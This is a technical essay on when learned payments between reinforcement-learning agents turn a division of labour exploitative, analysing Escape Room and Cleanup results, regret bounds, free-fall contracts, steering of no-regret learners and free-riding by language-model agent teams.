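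The equality index assumes that returns are positive. In Escape Room with a prize of 1.1, if the agent that pulls the lever is not paid, the two agents' returns are 1.1 and −1. For two agents, the index is 1 minus the gap between their returns divided by twice the sum. Here the gap is 2.1 and the sum is 0.1, so the index is 1 − 2.1/0.2 = −9.5, on a scale that should run from 0 to 1. With a prize of 10, the same behaviour gives 0.39. Most of the difference arises because the sum is close to zero in the first case.

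If the sum is negative, the error goes the other way. For the two prisoners serving one and six years, the index is 1.36, higher than the score for perfect equality. If the sum is zero, the index is undefined. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) adds a small constant to the denominator of the Gini coefficient, which prevents division by zero but barely changes the −9.5.

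The problem is well known outside machine learning. *Study of the Wealth Inequality in the Minority Game* uses a modified Gini index because its players can be in debt. *Beware the Gini Index! A New Inequality Measure* (2021) proposes dividing the variance of the values by the average of their squares, which always gives a number between 0 (equal) and 1. In the usual Escape Room, this measure is 0.60 with a payment of 0, 0.50 with a payment of 1, and 0.01 with a payment of 5. For returns of 1.1 and −1, it is just under 1, which is sensible because one agent's gain nearly matches the other's loss.

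Formulas that build fairness into the agents themselves have the same problem. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, gave agents an objective from the same mathematical family as alpha-fairness and found it "problematic when the rewards are negative". To fix this, they scored gains and losses separately and subtracted one score from the other. But when the exponent that controls fairness is below zero, the corrected formula gives returns of 10 and −1 a score of 0, the same as if neither agent had earned anything.

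Even where the index works as intended, it can be high because everyone is doing equally badly. Chelărescu's independent learners, with −1 each, have an equality index of exactly 1. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024), where the players drew on a common pool, the Gini coefficient was lowest after welfare had collapsed, since nobody was getting anything. The 2017 work that introduced the equality index presented it as one of four measures, because no single number can track a group with mixed motives.

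Demir and colleagues argue that equal returns may be the wrong goal when agents differ, because a disadvantaged agent that compares raw rewards may defect just to close the gap. They propose comparing where each agent's reward falls within its own range of possible rewards. Both prisoners then score 0.67 for mutual cooperation, and the extra five years no longer affect the comparison. For sequential games, they take the range from the rewards an agent has received so far. This could hide exploitation, because an agent that has never been through the door has received nothing better than its wage for pulling the lever, so even a poor wage may put it near the top of its range.

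### What to count as an agent's return

All of these measures need a return for each agent, which can be calculated in three ways. Suppose the door prize is 1.1, the agent at the door pays 2, and each agent would have received 0 by staying put.

| What counts | Door agent | Lever agent | Worse off than at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment reward only | 1.1 | −1 | Lever agent, by 1 |
| Environment reward plus payments received | 1.1 | 1 | Neither |
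| Net return | −0.9 | 1 | Door agent, by 0.9 |

The same episode can show an exploited worker, no exploitation, or an exploited employer, depending on which payments are counted. Chelărescu's written definition adds the incentives an agent receives but doesn't mention subtracting those it gives. The thesis must subtract them in practice, because it reports a return of −60 for the paying agent in Cleanup, where agents can lose points only by making payments. Yang and colleagues report net returns for individual runs of Escape Room. For Cleanup, they show environment rewards separately from the incentives that the cleaner and the harvester received, so a reader has to combine the two to judge how each agent fared.

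Net return is usually the right measure, provided the payer really gives something up. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) ensures this by having each agent keep a fixed share of its own reward and pass the rest to the others. An agent's reward after transfers is then what it keeps plus what it receives. In LIO, the cost of paying can have almost no weight in the giver's learning, as is the case in Cleanup. The agent then had little reason to avoid the recorded loss of −60, so it is hard to argue that anyone exploited it.

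### Exploitability is a different quantity

Game theorists use the similar term "exploitability" differently. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is always the other's loss, a strategy's exploitability is how much its user could lose to the best possible opponent, compared with what perfect play would secure. It describes the strategy's worst case, regardless of the actual opponent. As Chelărescu notes, work on exploitability doesn't carry over directly to games with mixed motives.

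*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a related idea, calling an agent robust against exploitation if it stops cooperating once it has evidence that the other agent is uncooperative. An agent can lack this robustness without being exploited. Suppose a lever agent receives 5 points an episode and would go on working if the payments stopped. It ends with 4 points, well above any reasonable baseline, so its exploitation measure is 0, but a less generous partner could withhold all 5 points. An agent can also be exploited despite being robust. If it works for exactly 1 point and stops as soon as the pay drops, it will not be pushed far below 0, yet its partner takes the entire surplus.

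*M3-BENCH* (2026), a test of how language-model agents behave in mixed-motive games, counts how often an agent takes advantage of a cooperative partner, for instance by defecting when the partner cooperates. This count is easy to observe and needs no baseline, but it works less well when cooperation requires agents to take different roles. If pulling the lever counts as cooperating and going through the door counts as defecting, the door agent has an exploitation rate of 100 percent whether it pays 0 or 5.

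### What an experiment should report

Most of these disagreements would be easy to settle if experiments published the underlying numbers. A reader needs the following to check a claim that incentives led to exploitation, or that they didn't:

- Each agent's environment reward, payments received and payments given, listed separately for every run. Averages over all agents hide the problem, and so do averages over runs in which the agents swap roles.
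- The alternative used as a baseline, including who refuses, from what point, and whether the agents relearn. The return an agent could guarantee itself belongs next to it.
- The settings of the baseline learners, especially how often they still act at random. Random moves cost points, so a difference in exploration can look like an effect of incentives.
- The plain difference from the baseline, with its spread across runs, before anyone sets the negative values to zero.
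- The timing of payments and returns over the whole of training, since an agent can earn a fair wage early on and nothing later.
- Who did the costly work. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) counts the squares of waste that agents clear in Cleanup, and the equivalent in Escape Room is the number of lever pulls.
- The lowest return and the collective return alongside any index of equality, and an index that can handle negative returns if there are any.

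## Why does an agent keep working after its pay falls below its cost?

At first, the recipient is paid more than the work costs it, so it learns to work in almost every episode. By then a smaller payment hardly changes what the recipient does, so the giver learns to pay less and can end up paying nothing. Once the payment is below the cost, the recipient's policy starts to shift back towards not working, but this may happen so slowly that the recipient works at a loss for thousands of episodes.

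Chelărescu describes exploitation as a giver bringing about a policy that benefits both sides at first, then stopping payment once that policy has settled. Human workers could go on strike at that point, but a LIO recipient can rely only on its own learning. How much it loses depends on how fast it unlearns the policy compared with how fast it learned it.

### How the giver comes to pay less

In LIO, the pay cut results from the two terms of the giver's objective, without being planned. One term credits a payment for its effect on the recipient's next policy update, and the other penalizes the payment's size.

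Suppose the recipient works with probability s and learns by policy gradient. A slightly larger payment then raises its probability of working after the next update by an amount proportional to [s(1 − s)]². One factor of s(1 − s) comes from the size of the update, and the other from how much the update changes the probability. The squared factor is 0.0625 at s = 0.5 and about 0.0023 at s = 0.95, roughly 28 times smaller. The expected cost of a larger payment also rises, because the recipient collects it in 95 percent of episodes instead of 50. A payment that was worthwhile when the recipient worked half the time can therefore stop being worthwhile once the recipient works reliably.

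This calculation covers only one update, so it leaves out how a long spell of low pay would gradually drive the recipient away. If the recipient starts to drift away, s(1 − s) grows and paying becomes worthwhile again, so pay should probably become low or irregular rather than stop completely. Yang and colleagues saw something like this in the symmetric Escape Room. In one two-agent run, the door agent did not always pay, and they suggest that LIO's model of the recipient's learning lets the door agent skip payments when the recipient already leans strongly towards the lever. Across all runs, payments to the lever agents were still above zero at the end of training.

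### Underpayment in the asymmetric Escape Room

An appendix to the same paper has the clearest case with the usual door prize of 10. Yang and colleagues used a LIO agent for the door and a plain policy gradient learner for the lever in the asymmetric Escape Room, where the roles are fixed. The door agent saw the lever agent's move before choosing its own, and it lost 1 point each step that the lever agent did not pull the lever.

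The pair quickly reached a combined return near 9, the highest possible. Two plain learners never cooperated, and giving the door agent an ordinary "give reward" action didn't help. A LOLA agent with that action succeeded in 2 of 20 runs. Yang and colleagues also built a method in which the door agent kept its behaviour fixed over many of the recipient's episodes before learning from the result. It improved the combined return too, but much more gradually than LIO.

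The lever agent fared worse, with an average reward, including payments, between −1 and 0. It was paid, but less than the 1 point it lost by pulling the lever, and it could have earned 0 by never moving.

Yang and colleagues attribute the shortfall to declining exploration during training. Early payments bias the lever agent towards pulling. Its rate of random exploration then falls, so it may not go back to staying put even when the payments no longer cover its cost. The door agent therefore doesn't have to keep paying more than 1.

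This is their interpretation of the learning curves, and exploration may be only part of the explanation. A policy gradient agent can unlearn the lever without trying anything else, since each loss there makes the agent slightly less likely to choose the lever again. But that correction is proportional to 1 − s, so it shrinks as the policy becomes more certain. Exploration matters more for an actor-critic agent. Once its second network predicts a return of −1, another −1 produces no correction, and only an occasional episode of staying put can reveal that a return of 0 was available.

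The random exploration that helps an agent quit unpaid work can also make it quit work that pays well. In Cleanup, where the agents never stopped exploring, one agent had been cleaning the river consistently but temporarily quit near episode 30,000. Yang and colleagues attributed this to payments for the wrong actions.

A variant of LIO suggests that an agent pays less when it measures the effect of its payments more accurately. The variant updated the recipient and the giver from the same episode, instead of waiting to see how the recipient behaved afterwards. Its door agent earned less and paid more than it needed to get the lever agent to move. In standard LIO, which measures the effect more accurately, the lever agent's pay ended up below its cost.

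### A door prize of 1.1

Chelărescu ran two LIO agents on default settings in the symmetric game, with a door prize of 1.1. One learned to collect the prize. The other kept going to the lever after the payments had stopped and ended with less than the 0 that independent learners got in the same game.

The evidence is limited to one pair of learning curves over 100,000 time steps in a master's thesis. The thesis doesn't state the number of runs, so we can't tell how often two LIO agents end up like this.

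The game also allows only a narrow range of fair payments. If the door agent pays p, it keeps 1.1 − p and the lever agent gets p − 1, so only payments between 1 and 1.1 benefit both. LIO's payments in Escape Room can range from 0 to 2, so these cover a twentieth of the possible range. The small prize may not have caused the underpayment, since Yang and colleagues' lever agent also ended up being paid less than its cost with a prize of 10, where any payment between 1 and 10 would have benefited both agents.

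A pay cut doesn't always succeed, either. When Chelărescu ran LIO agents in Cleanup, the agent that picked apples was paying more than it earned, and as soon as it tried to pay less, its partner stopped cooperating. Whether a cut succeeds seems to depend on how quickly the recipient's policy can change back.

### How long can the loss last?

A model with one recipient and one decision makes this precise. Let x be the strength of the recipient's preference for working, and let it work with probability

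$$s(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

At x = 0 it works half of the time, and at x = 3 about 95 percent of the time. Work costs 1 point and earns a payment p, while staying put earns 0, so the expected return per episode is s(x)(p − 1). The recipient follows the exact gradient of this return at learning rate b. In continuous time, with one unit per episode, its preference changes according to

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=b\,s(x)\,\bigl(1-s(x)\bigr)\,(p-1)$$

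Its total gain G grows at the rate s(x)(p − 1). Dividing one rate by the other shows how much it gains for each unit of change in x:

$$\frac{dG}{dx}=\frac{1}{b\,(1-s(x))}=\frac{1+e^{x}}{b}$$

Adding this up between a starting preference x₀ and a final preference x₁ gives

$$G=\frac{F(x_1)-F(x_0)}{b},\qquad F(x)=x+e^{x}$$

The payment no longer appears in the formula, so the recipient's total gain over a given change in x does not depend on it. A larger payment only moves the preference faster. Raising x from 0 to 3 at b = 0.1 takes about 260 episodes with a payment of 2 and about 2,600 with a payment of 1.1, and earns the recipient about 221 points in both cases.

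Now let the giver stop paying.

| | Learning rate | Payment | Episodes | Recipient's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x rises from 0 to 3 | 0.1 | 2 | 260 | +221 |
| x falls back to 0, same rate | 0.1 | 0 | 260 | −221 |
| x falls back to 0, a tenth of the rate | 0.01 | 0 | 2,604 | −2,209 |

With a constant learning rate, when the recipient's inclination to work returns to its starting level, it has lost exactly as many points as it gained, however the giver timed the payments. While its inclination is still above that level, it is ahead overall, even if it is currently losing points. If the giver never pays, x falls below 0, but the agent works less and less, so its total loss grows only with the logarithm of time. At b = 0.1, the loss is about 79 points after 10,000 episodes, or less than 0.01 per episode.

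An agent becomes exploitable in this model when its learning slows down. If its learning rate drops from 0.1 to 0.01 between the rise and the fall, each underpaid episode corrects its policy by only a tenth as much. The agent gains about 221 points and loses about 2,209, which leaves it almost 2,000 points below an agent that never worked. An agent that learned slowly while its pay was good and quickly once that pay fell below its cost would instead gain about 2,209 points and lose about 221.

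It is normal practice in machine learning to lower the learning rate during training, since smaller steps help a policy settle. A common schedule makes the rate proportional to 1/√t, where t counts the episodes so far. The rates over the first quarter of training then add up to as much as those over the remaining three quarters. If the giver pays 2 per episode for the first quarter and nothing afterwards, the recipient's preference for working rises during that quarter and takes the rest of training to come back down. In a long run, the recipient works in nearly every episode. Each episode of work costs it 1 point, so it gains 1 point per episode in the first quarter and loses 1 point per episode afterwards. Averaged over training, the giver pays 0.5 per episode and the recipient loses 0.5.

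In the settings that Yang and colleagues published for the symmetric two-agent game, the learning rates of the policies stay constant and only the share of random moves falls. According to the model, a lever agent that learns at a constant rate and still favours the lever has gained more than it has lost over training as a whole. A return below 0 late in training shows that the agent is being underpaid by then, but it may have earned more in the early episodes than it has lost since. Adding up its returns from the first episode would show whether it did. The model leaves out random moves, which lose the agent points, and the noise of learning from sampled episodes, so it can't predict whether the total would be positive for a neural network.

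### What a no-regret learner is safe from

The model describes one learning rule. Learning theory has a more general guarantee, based on regret, which is how much better an agent would have done by sticking to the best single action throughout. Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, include payments in the calculation. Apart from a scaling factor, their regret after T rounds is

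$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)=\max_{a}\sum_{t=1}^{T}v_t(a)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}v_t(a_t)$$

Here v_t(a) is the payoff action a would have earned in round t, including any payment offered for it, and a_t is the action the agent took. A no-regret learner is one whose regret grows more slowly than T, typically like √T, so its average regret per round goes to zero.

Suppose one of the actions is to stay put, and that it always brings the same amount d, whatever the others do. The best single action in hindsight must have been worth at least d per round, so

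$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}v_t(a_t)\;\ge\; d-\frac{\mathrm{Reg}(T)}{T}$$

In Escape Room, d is 0. A lever agent whose regret over T episodes is at most 2√T points can lose at most 200 points over 10,000 episodes, or 0.02 per episode, and at most 0.002 per episode over a million. No sequence of payments can keep such an agent's average payoff far below its outside option, so a giver that wants it to work all the time must pay at least about 1 per episode on average.

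The guarantee concerns the average over the whole run, so it allows a long unpaid stretch at the end if the agent earned enough beforehand to make up for it. It also doesn't apply to every learning agent. The recipient with the 1/√t schedule averages −0.5 against an outside option of 0, so its regret grows in proportion to T. LIO's recipients are neural networks trained by policy gradient, and neither Yang and colleagues nor Chelărescu shows that they have low regret.

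Low regret is very weak evidence of how the agents share the surplus. For example, a lever agent that receives a steady payment of 1 has no regret, even though the door agent keeps the whole surplus.

Regret also takes the other agents' behaviour as given, because its formula changes only the agent's own actions. In the symmetric game, a lever agent whose partner is at the door would have got −1 by going there too, so working for a payment of 1 looks like the best it could do. But the partner might have learned to pull the lever if the agent had refused from the start, and regret doesn't account for this.

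### Contracts that pay first and stop later

*Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) addresses whether an employer that knows how a no-regret worker learns can profit by timing its payments, even if the worker is safe on average. In the paper's model, the employer cannot see the worker's effort and pays according to the result.

They focus on mean-based learners, which keep a running total of what each action would have earned so far and rarely choose one whose total is well behind the best. Standard methods such as multiplicative weights are of this type. In their main example, a successful project is worth 1 to the employer, and the worker has three options:

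| | Cost to the worker | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| No effort | 0 | 0 |
| Some effort | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Full effort | 1/2 | 1 |

If the employer offers the same share of the proceeds in every round, it can earn at most 1/3 per round. It can get this by offering a share of 1/3, which is just enough for some effort, or 2/3, which is just enough for full effort.

Suppose the paying agent offers slightly more than 2/3 for the first half of the run and nothing for the second half. In the first half, the worker makes a full effort and earns about 1/6 per round. By the halfway point, its running totals for some effort and full effort are both about T/12, and its total for no effort is 0. Once the pay stops, the total for full effort falls by 1/2 per round and the total for some effort by only 1/6, so the worker switches to some effort at once. It stays there because that total takes the whole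 second half to fall to 0, the total for no effort.

| | First half | Second half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker's choice | Full effort | Some effort | |
| Worker's gain per round | 1/6 | −1/6 | 0 |
| Employer's gain per round | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/12 |

The employer earns 5/12 per round instead of 1/3, a quarter more. The worker ends with a net payoff of zero, the same as if it had never worked, so the regret guarantee holds. It works without pay for half of the run because its gains from earlier rounds still count in its totals.

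Guruganesh and colleagues call this a free-fall contract and prove that, under certain conditions, no other sequence of payments does better for the employer:

- The worker is mean-based, and the employer has to reckon with the least favourable algorithm of that type.
- Payments are never negative.
- Each project either succeeds or fails, or the employer offers only a fixed share of the proceeds. The result also covers richer outcomes if the employer picks one pay scale and multiplies it up or down over time.
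- The employer knows how long the relationship will last.

Without the restriction on pay scales, a free-fall contract may not be best. Guruganesh and colleagues used a computer search to find an example with four actions in which the best free-fall contract earns the employer at most 0.753 per round, while another sequence earns at least 0.764.

Knowing the end date matters more, because the extra profit comes from letting the average pay on which the worker bases its choices fall, and it can fall only so far before the worker quits. An employer that doesn't know the date may stop paying too early and lose the worker, or stop too late and overpay. If the range of possible end dates is wide enough, no strategy can guarantee a given percentage advantage over the best steady contract for every date in it, however small that advantage is.

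In Escape Room, the door agent can't profit from timing its payments, because the lever agent has no middle option between pulling the lever and staying put. If the door agent pays 2 per episode for the first half of the run and then nothing, a mean-based lever agent gains 1 point per episode in the first half, loses 1 per episode in the second, and is about to quit when the run ends. The door agent has paid an average of 1 per episode, the same as the lowest steady wage that keeps the lever agent working. To get the work for less than it costs, the door agent needs a lever agent whose learning slows down.

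A worker can also protect itself with a stricter learning rule. An agent has low swap regret if it couldn't have gained much by replacing every use of one action with another. The worker in the example doesn't have low swap regret, because it made some effort only in the second half, lost 1/6 each time, and would have been T/12 better off making no effort in those rounds. When a worker has low swap regret, the employer can't earn more by changing the contract over time than by offering the best steady one.

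The stricter rule isn't always the better choice. Guruganesh and colleagues construct a family of games with n actions where the best steady contract gets very little work done. Generous early pay leads the worker to much more productive actions, and the worker keeps part of the benefit after the pay stops. Compared with the best steady contract, the total gain is larger by a factor of order n and the worker's gain by a factor of order log n. A worker with low swap regret would have received the steady contract and earned less. So a period of unpaid work doesn't by itself show that an agent was worse off, and the comparison has to cover the whole run.

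*Robust Learning with Private Information* (2025) studies the choice of learning rule from the worker's side. It treats the algorithm as a commitment that an agent makes without knowing how the other side will behave. It proves an impossibility result for standard no-regret algorithms and constructs rules that do better under this uncertainty. An agent facing an unknown payer may therefore want a learning rule that offers more than low regret.

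### Payments that fade away

An agent can also have a harmless reason to keep working after its pay falls. Once everyone in a group uses the same convention, each member does best by following it, even without being paid. Zhang and colleagues study steering, in which a third party, the mediator, uses temporary payments to move no-regret learners to an outcome of this kind.

In the basic version, the mediator knows the game and an upper limit on each player's regret. Its target must be a pure Nash equilibrium of the game without payments, and its payments can't be negative. Steering succeeds if the average payment per round goes to zero and the outcomes approach the target.

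A fixed total budget isn't enough. In a game with two conventions, players with low regret can stay with the wrong one in all but B² + 2B rounds, where B is the budget. With 10 points to spend, that is at most 120 rounds, however long the game goes on. But the total can grow more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average still vanishes. In games where all players move at once, and with rewards between 0 and 1, the following payment to each player works:

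- a small bonus α for playing its part in the target
- a further 1 point if it does so while at least one other player doesn't

The further point compensates the player for what it may lose when others deviate, so playing the target is always better by at least α. As the others fall into line, the mediator pays this compensation less often. With n players and regret of at most R(T), Zhang and colleagues set α to √ε, where ε = 4nR(T)/T, and prove that the average payment and the distance from the target are both at most 2√ε. This bound shrinks slowly. With two players and a regret of √T, it is about 0.18 after a million rounds and 0.06 after a hundred million.

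Steering is harder in games that unfold over several moves. If the mediator sees only the moves the players make, and not what they would have done elsewhere in the game, no fixed cap on its payment per round is enough for every game. Zhang and colleagues therefore let the cap grow with the length of the run.

Unpaid work at the lever doesn't meet the condition that the target be an equilibrium, because the agent does better by leaving. Fading payments therefore can't hold a no-regret learner there. *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (2025) proves a related limit on steering. In some games, steering fails if the average payment vanishes, even when the mediator also controls what information the players receive. In those games, the mediator has to keep paying a constant amount on average.

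Under these guarantees, whoever pays can choose the equilibrium. If a game has two stable outcomes and each player prefers a different one, a payer can steer the group to its own preferred outcome and then let the payments fade. The others stay there because any player that switched alone would do worse, and none of them has any regret.

The mediator in the basic version must know the players' preferences. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) drops this assumption and shows how a payer can infer those preferences from the way players respond to payments and signals. A major obstacle is that a no-regret algorithm's current behaviour depends on everything it has earned so far, so its reaction to today's offer is mixed with the effects of earlier ones. This dependence on past earnings is also why a mean-based worker keeps working after its pay has stopped.

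*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026) combines the two tasks. Its mediator does not know at first which recommendations the players would have reason to follow. It uses some rounds to learn this and the others to steer, and its estimates improve over time. The average payment still goes to zero, although the total may grow without limit.

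## When does a division of labour become exploitative?

A stable division of labour becomes exploitative when an agent in one of the roles gets a lower net return than it would have had without the arrangement. One example is an agent that is paid less for pulling a lever than pulling it costs. The exploited agent isn't always the one doing the costly work. In Cleanup, where one agent clears a river so that apples can grow in an orchard, Chelărescu found a much larger loss for the agent that picked the apples, because it was also the one paying.

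### Why agents specialise in Cleanup

An agent that both cleans and harvests spends much of its time walking. Crossing the 7 by 7 map takes up to 6 moves, so a round trip can take 12 of the 50 steps in an episode. On the 10 by 10 map it can take 18. Two agents that both do this also chase the same apples. If one stays at the river and the other in the orchard, the water stays clean and neither has to walk back and forth. The group collects more apples, but the agent in the orchard gets nearly all of them. As in Escape Room, the collective return doesn't reflect this imbalance or any payments that reduce it.

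Yang and colleagues report five runs of Cleanup, on two map sizes. The larger map is harsher because apples regrow more slowly and stop growing at a lower level of waste. On both maps, pairs of LIO agents collected many more apples than independent actor-critic learners, and came close to a centrally trained system that optimised the joint reward, a rough upper limit. The independent learners learned to clean but then competed for the apples. In the LIO pairs, one agent cleaned, and the other collected almost all the apples and paid the cleaner. By the end of training, the cleaner made no payments to the collector.

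To test what the harvester was paying for, Yang and colleagues paired it with three scripted agents. One moved around in the river without cleaning, one cleaned successfully, and one fired its cleaning beam but missed the waste. After 10,000, 30,000 and 35,000 training episodes, the harvester paid much more for successful cleaning than for misses. After 40,000, it was paying for misses as well. Its training partner had probably stopped missing by then, so the harvester may have forgotten the difference. These tests show that the harvester can pay for the right behaviour. They don't show whether it earns enough to cover the payments, and neither do the published Cleanup scores, which leave payments out.

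### A harvester that paid more than it earned

Chelărescu ran two LIO agents in Cleanup on default settings and reported a return of about +100 for the cleaner and −60 for the harvester. Independent learners got about 5 each. The group earned about 40 instead of 10, but the harvester did far worse than if neither agent had rewarded the other. The harvester's exploitation measure is 5 − (−60) = 65, and the cleaner's is 0.

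These figures imply that, if the cleaner ate no apples, the harvester collected about 40 and paid out about 100. The table shows how other payments would have divided the same harvest.

| Total payment per episode | Cleaner's net return | Harvester's net return | Worse off than an independent learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 | Cleaner, by 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 35 | Neither |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | Neither |
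| 35 | 35 | 5 | Neither |
| 100 | 100 | −60 | Harvester, by 65 |

Any payment between 5 and 35 points per 50-step episode, or 0.1 to 0.7 per step, would have left both agents at least as well off as independent learners. LIO allows up to 2 points per step in Cleanup, or 100 per episode, so the harvester seems to have paid the maximum nearly all the time. Even an incentive function that started in the middle of its range would pay 50 per episode before learning anything, which is already too much for the harvester to benefit.

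The evidence is thin. Chelărescu shows one pair of learning curves and doesn't give the number of runs or the size of the map. The horizontal axis is labelled up to 100,000 time steps. If that label is right, the agents trained for only about 2,000 episodes, a small fraction of the number Yang and colleagues used. The payments might have settled at a lower level with more training.

The two agents also kept swapping roles. If each spent half its time as the cleaner, at the returns given above, both would average (100 − 60)/2 = 20 per episode, four times what independent learners got. The harvester loses badly in any single episode, but perhaps neither agent was exploited over all of training. Settling this would require adding up each agent's returns across all episodes.

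### Why the payer loses in one game and the worker in the other

In Escape Room, the agent at the lever received too little reward, while in Cleanup the harvester gave away too much. One explanation is that the two games differ in how LIO counts the reward an agent gives away. This is an inference from the published settings, and neither Yang and colleagues nor Chelărescu tested it.

In Cleanup, the objective that trains a harvester's incentive function subtracts only 0.0001 for each point the harvester pays out. A harvester that collects 40 apples and pays out 100 points therefore scores 40 − 0.01 = 39.99. Cutting the payment to 20 would raise its net return by 80 points but its objective by only 0.008. If the cut also lost it more than one apple every 125 episodes, the objective would fall. The harvester's ordinary policy ignores the payments, so little in its training pushes it to reduce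 them.

In Escape Room the weight is 1.0, but its effect isn't 10,000 times as strong as in Cleanup. The cost in Escape Room has its own optimiser, Adam, which divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size and so largely cancels the effect of the weight. The steady downward push that this separate optimiser gives the payments probably matters more than the weight. Yang and colleagues don't mention a separate optimiser for Cleanup. If there was none, the tiny cost was added to a noisy estimate of the benefit and would have been hard to detect.

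The Prisoner's Dilemma is a further test because the weight there is 0. When Yang and colleagues paired a LIO agent with a plain policy gradient learner, the LIO agent defected and its partner cooperated, which gives them 0 and −3 a round before payments. If the LIO agent pays p, the net returns are −p and p − 3. Without incentives, both would have defected and received −2 each, so both benefit only if p is between 1 and 2. At the maximum payment of 3, the LIO agent would receive −3, which is less than it would have received without incentives. If the explanation is right, its payments should often be above 2. The published curve can't be used to check this, because it shows only the sum of the two returns, which is −3 for every value of p.

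Chelărescu's harvester tried to pay less before the cleaner quit, which counts against this explanation, because an agent that gives its spending little weight has no reason to cut it. The payments may instead have fallen as a side effect of learning, for instance if the harvester stopped linking them to what they bought, but the thesis doesn't give enough detail to tell.

The games also differ in what a worker gets when it stops working. A lever agent that quits gets 0. A cleaner that quits can go and eat the apples its own work has produced, so it has much more to gain from quitting, at least until the river fills with waste again. This difference alone could explain why pay cuts succeed in Escape Room and fail in Cleanup. To separate the two explanations, one could run Cleanup several times, changing only the cost weight. If the weight is responsible, the payments should fall as the weight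 rises.

### Cleaners and eaters without payments

A division of labour can also leave an agent with nothing when no agent is able to pay another. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) studied agents that cannot send rewards in a larger version of Cleanup, with a 25 by 18 map and 1,000 steps per episode. Most of the agents have a built-in concern for others, in the form of a term added to the reward they learn from. A benevolent agent gains when the others do well on average, and an inequity-averse agent is penalised for being ahead of or behind them. Some agents can read the others' rewards. The rest learn a model of their own reward and use it to estimate how well the others are doing.

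The researchers compared these agents with plain independent learners that use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common actor-critic method. They chose the settings using three training runs, then trained each method from scratch eight more times. The table lists the agents' average returns, from richest to poorest, in groups of three and seven.

| Agents in the group | Type of learner | Returns, highest to lowest | Collective return |
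|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Independent | 172, 153, 48 | 373 |
| 3 | Benevolent, reads others' rewards | 585, 425, 0 | 1,010 |
| 3 | Inequity-averse, estimates them | 257, 223, 209 | 689 |
| 7 | Independent | 70, 60, 51, 49, 47, 31, 5 | 313 |
| 7 | Benevolent, reads others' rewards | 568, 555, 545, 541, 401, 0, 0 | 2,609 |
| 7 | Inequity-averse, estimates them | 178, 166, 162, 155, 150, 142, 116 | 1,069 |

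The benevolent groups produced the most but left at least one agent with no apples. In groups of five, they collected 1,530 apples. The richest agent ate a third of them and did almost no cleaning, while the two poorest did 96 percent of it. Mohamed and colleagues plotted nine types of learner with a built-in concern for others, and four left their poorest agent with close to nothing. That agent's return stopped rising within the first two million steps of training and never recovered.

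A benevolent cleaner has little reason to leave the river, because the apples that others eat count towards its own objective. It makes little difference to the cleaner which agent eats an apple, so this kind of preference gives it no reason to take turns.

It is unclear whether these cleaners are exploited. In groups of three, the poorest agent's return falls from 48 among independent learners to 0 among benevolent ones, which suggests a loss, although the 48 is uncertain by about 45 points either way. But the cleaner may be doing well by its own objective, and the agents that eat the apples did nothing to make it clean, since the designers gave it its concern for others. A LIO payment also changes what an agent learns from, but another agent makes that change and profits from it, which is closer to what people usually mean by exploitation.

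The answer also depends on when the agents' returns are compared. All the agents start out alike, so before training each has the same chance of becoming the cleaner. In groups of three, the expected return is 1,010/3, or about 337, compared with 124 for an independent learner. An agent that didn't know its future role would therefore do better to join the benevolent group. Once the roles have settled, however, the cleaner gets 0 in every episode.

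Agents in Cleanup can also split the work and the apples almost equally. In one type of five-agent inequity-averse group, each agent did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples. The group collected 1,353 apples, about 12 percent fewer than the benevolent group, and its poorest agent got 252. These agents counted the apples that a cleaner could expect to eat soon, so a cleaner didn't look poor just because it hadn't eaten yet.

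### Telling specialisation from free-riding

When fewer agents do the cleaning, those who still clean may have specialised, or the others may have stopped contributing. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSocialJax*, used two measures to distinguish these cases in teams of language-model agents. In their version of the game Cleanup, agents have to discover which pairs of tools clear which kinds of waste. They play five trials of up to 400 steps under the same rules. They cannot talk to one another or see one another's scores, but each keeps notes from one trial to the next.

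The first measure is the effective number of cleaners:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

Here s is an agent's share of the waste the team cleared. The effective number of cleaners is 5 when five agents clean equally and 1 when a single agent does all the cleaning. If one agent does 60 percent of the work and four others do 10 percent each, the sum of squares is 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40, so the effective number is 1/0.40 = 2.5.

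Guo and colleagues tested eight models, each in teams of five copies, on three randomly drawn versions of the game. The effective number of cleaners fell over the trials for nearly every model. Teams of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemma 4 31B kept their total cleaning and their returns high, which suggests specialisation. Teams of GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did less total cleaning in later trials and earned less, which points to free-riding.

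The agents' notes show how free-riding can begin. One GPT-6-Sol agent cleared no waste in the first two trials and ate 10 apples in the first and 15 in the second. Its experiments with tools had failed, while three teammates had found combinations that worked, so it concluded that it should let them clean while it harvested. An agent sees only its own apples, so it can easily credit a good trial to its harvesting and overlook the cleaning that made the apples grow.

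Total cleaning is a good test of whether a team still produces what it needs, but not of whether the cleaners get anything in return. By that measure, the benevolent groups that Mohamed and colleagues trained would pass as specialists, since they kept the river clean enough to produce more apples than most of the alternatives, even though a cleaner got nothing. A test for exploitation also needs each cleaner's net return and an estimate of what that cleaner would have received otherwise.

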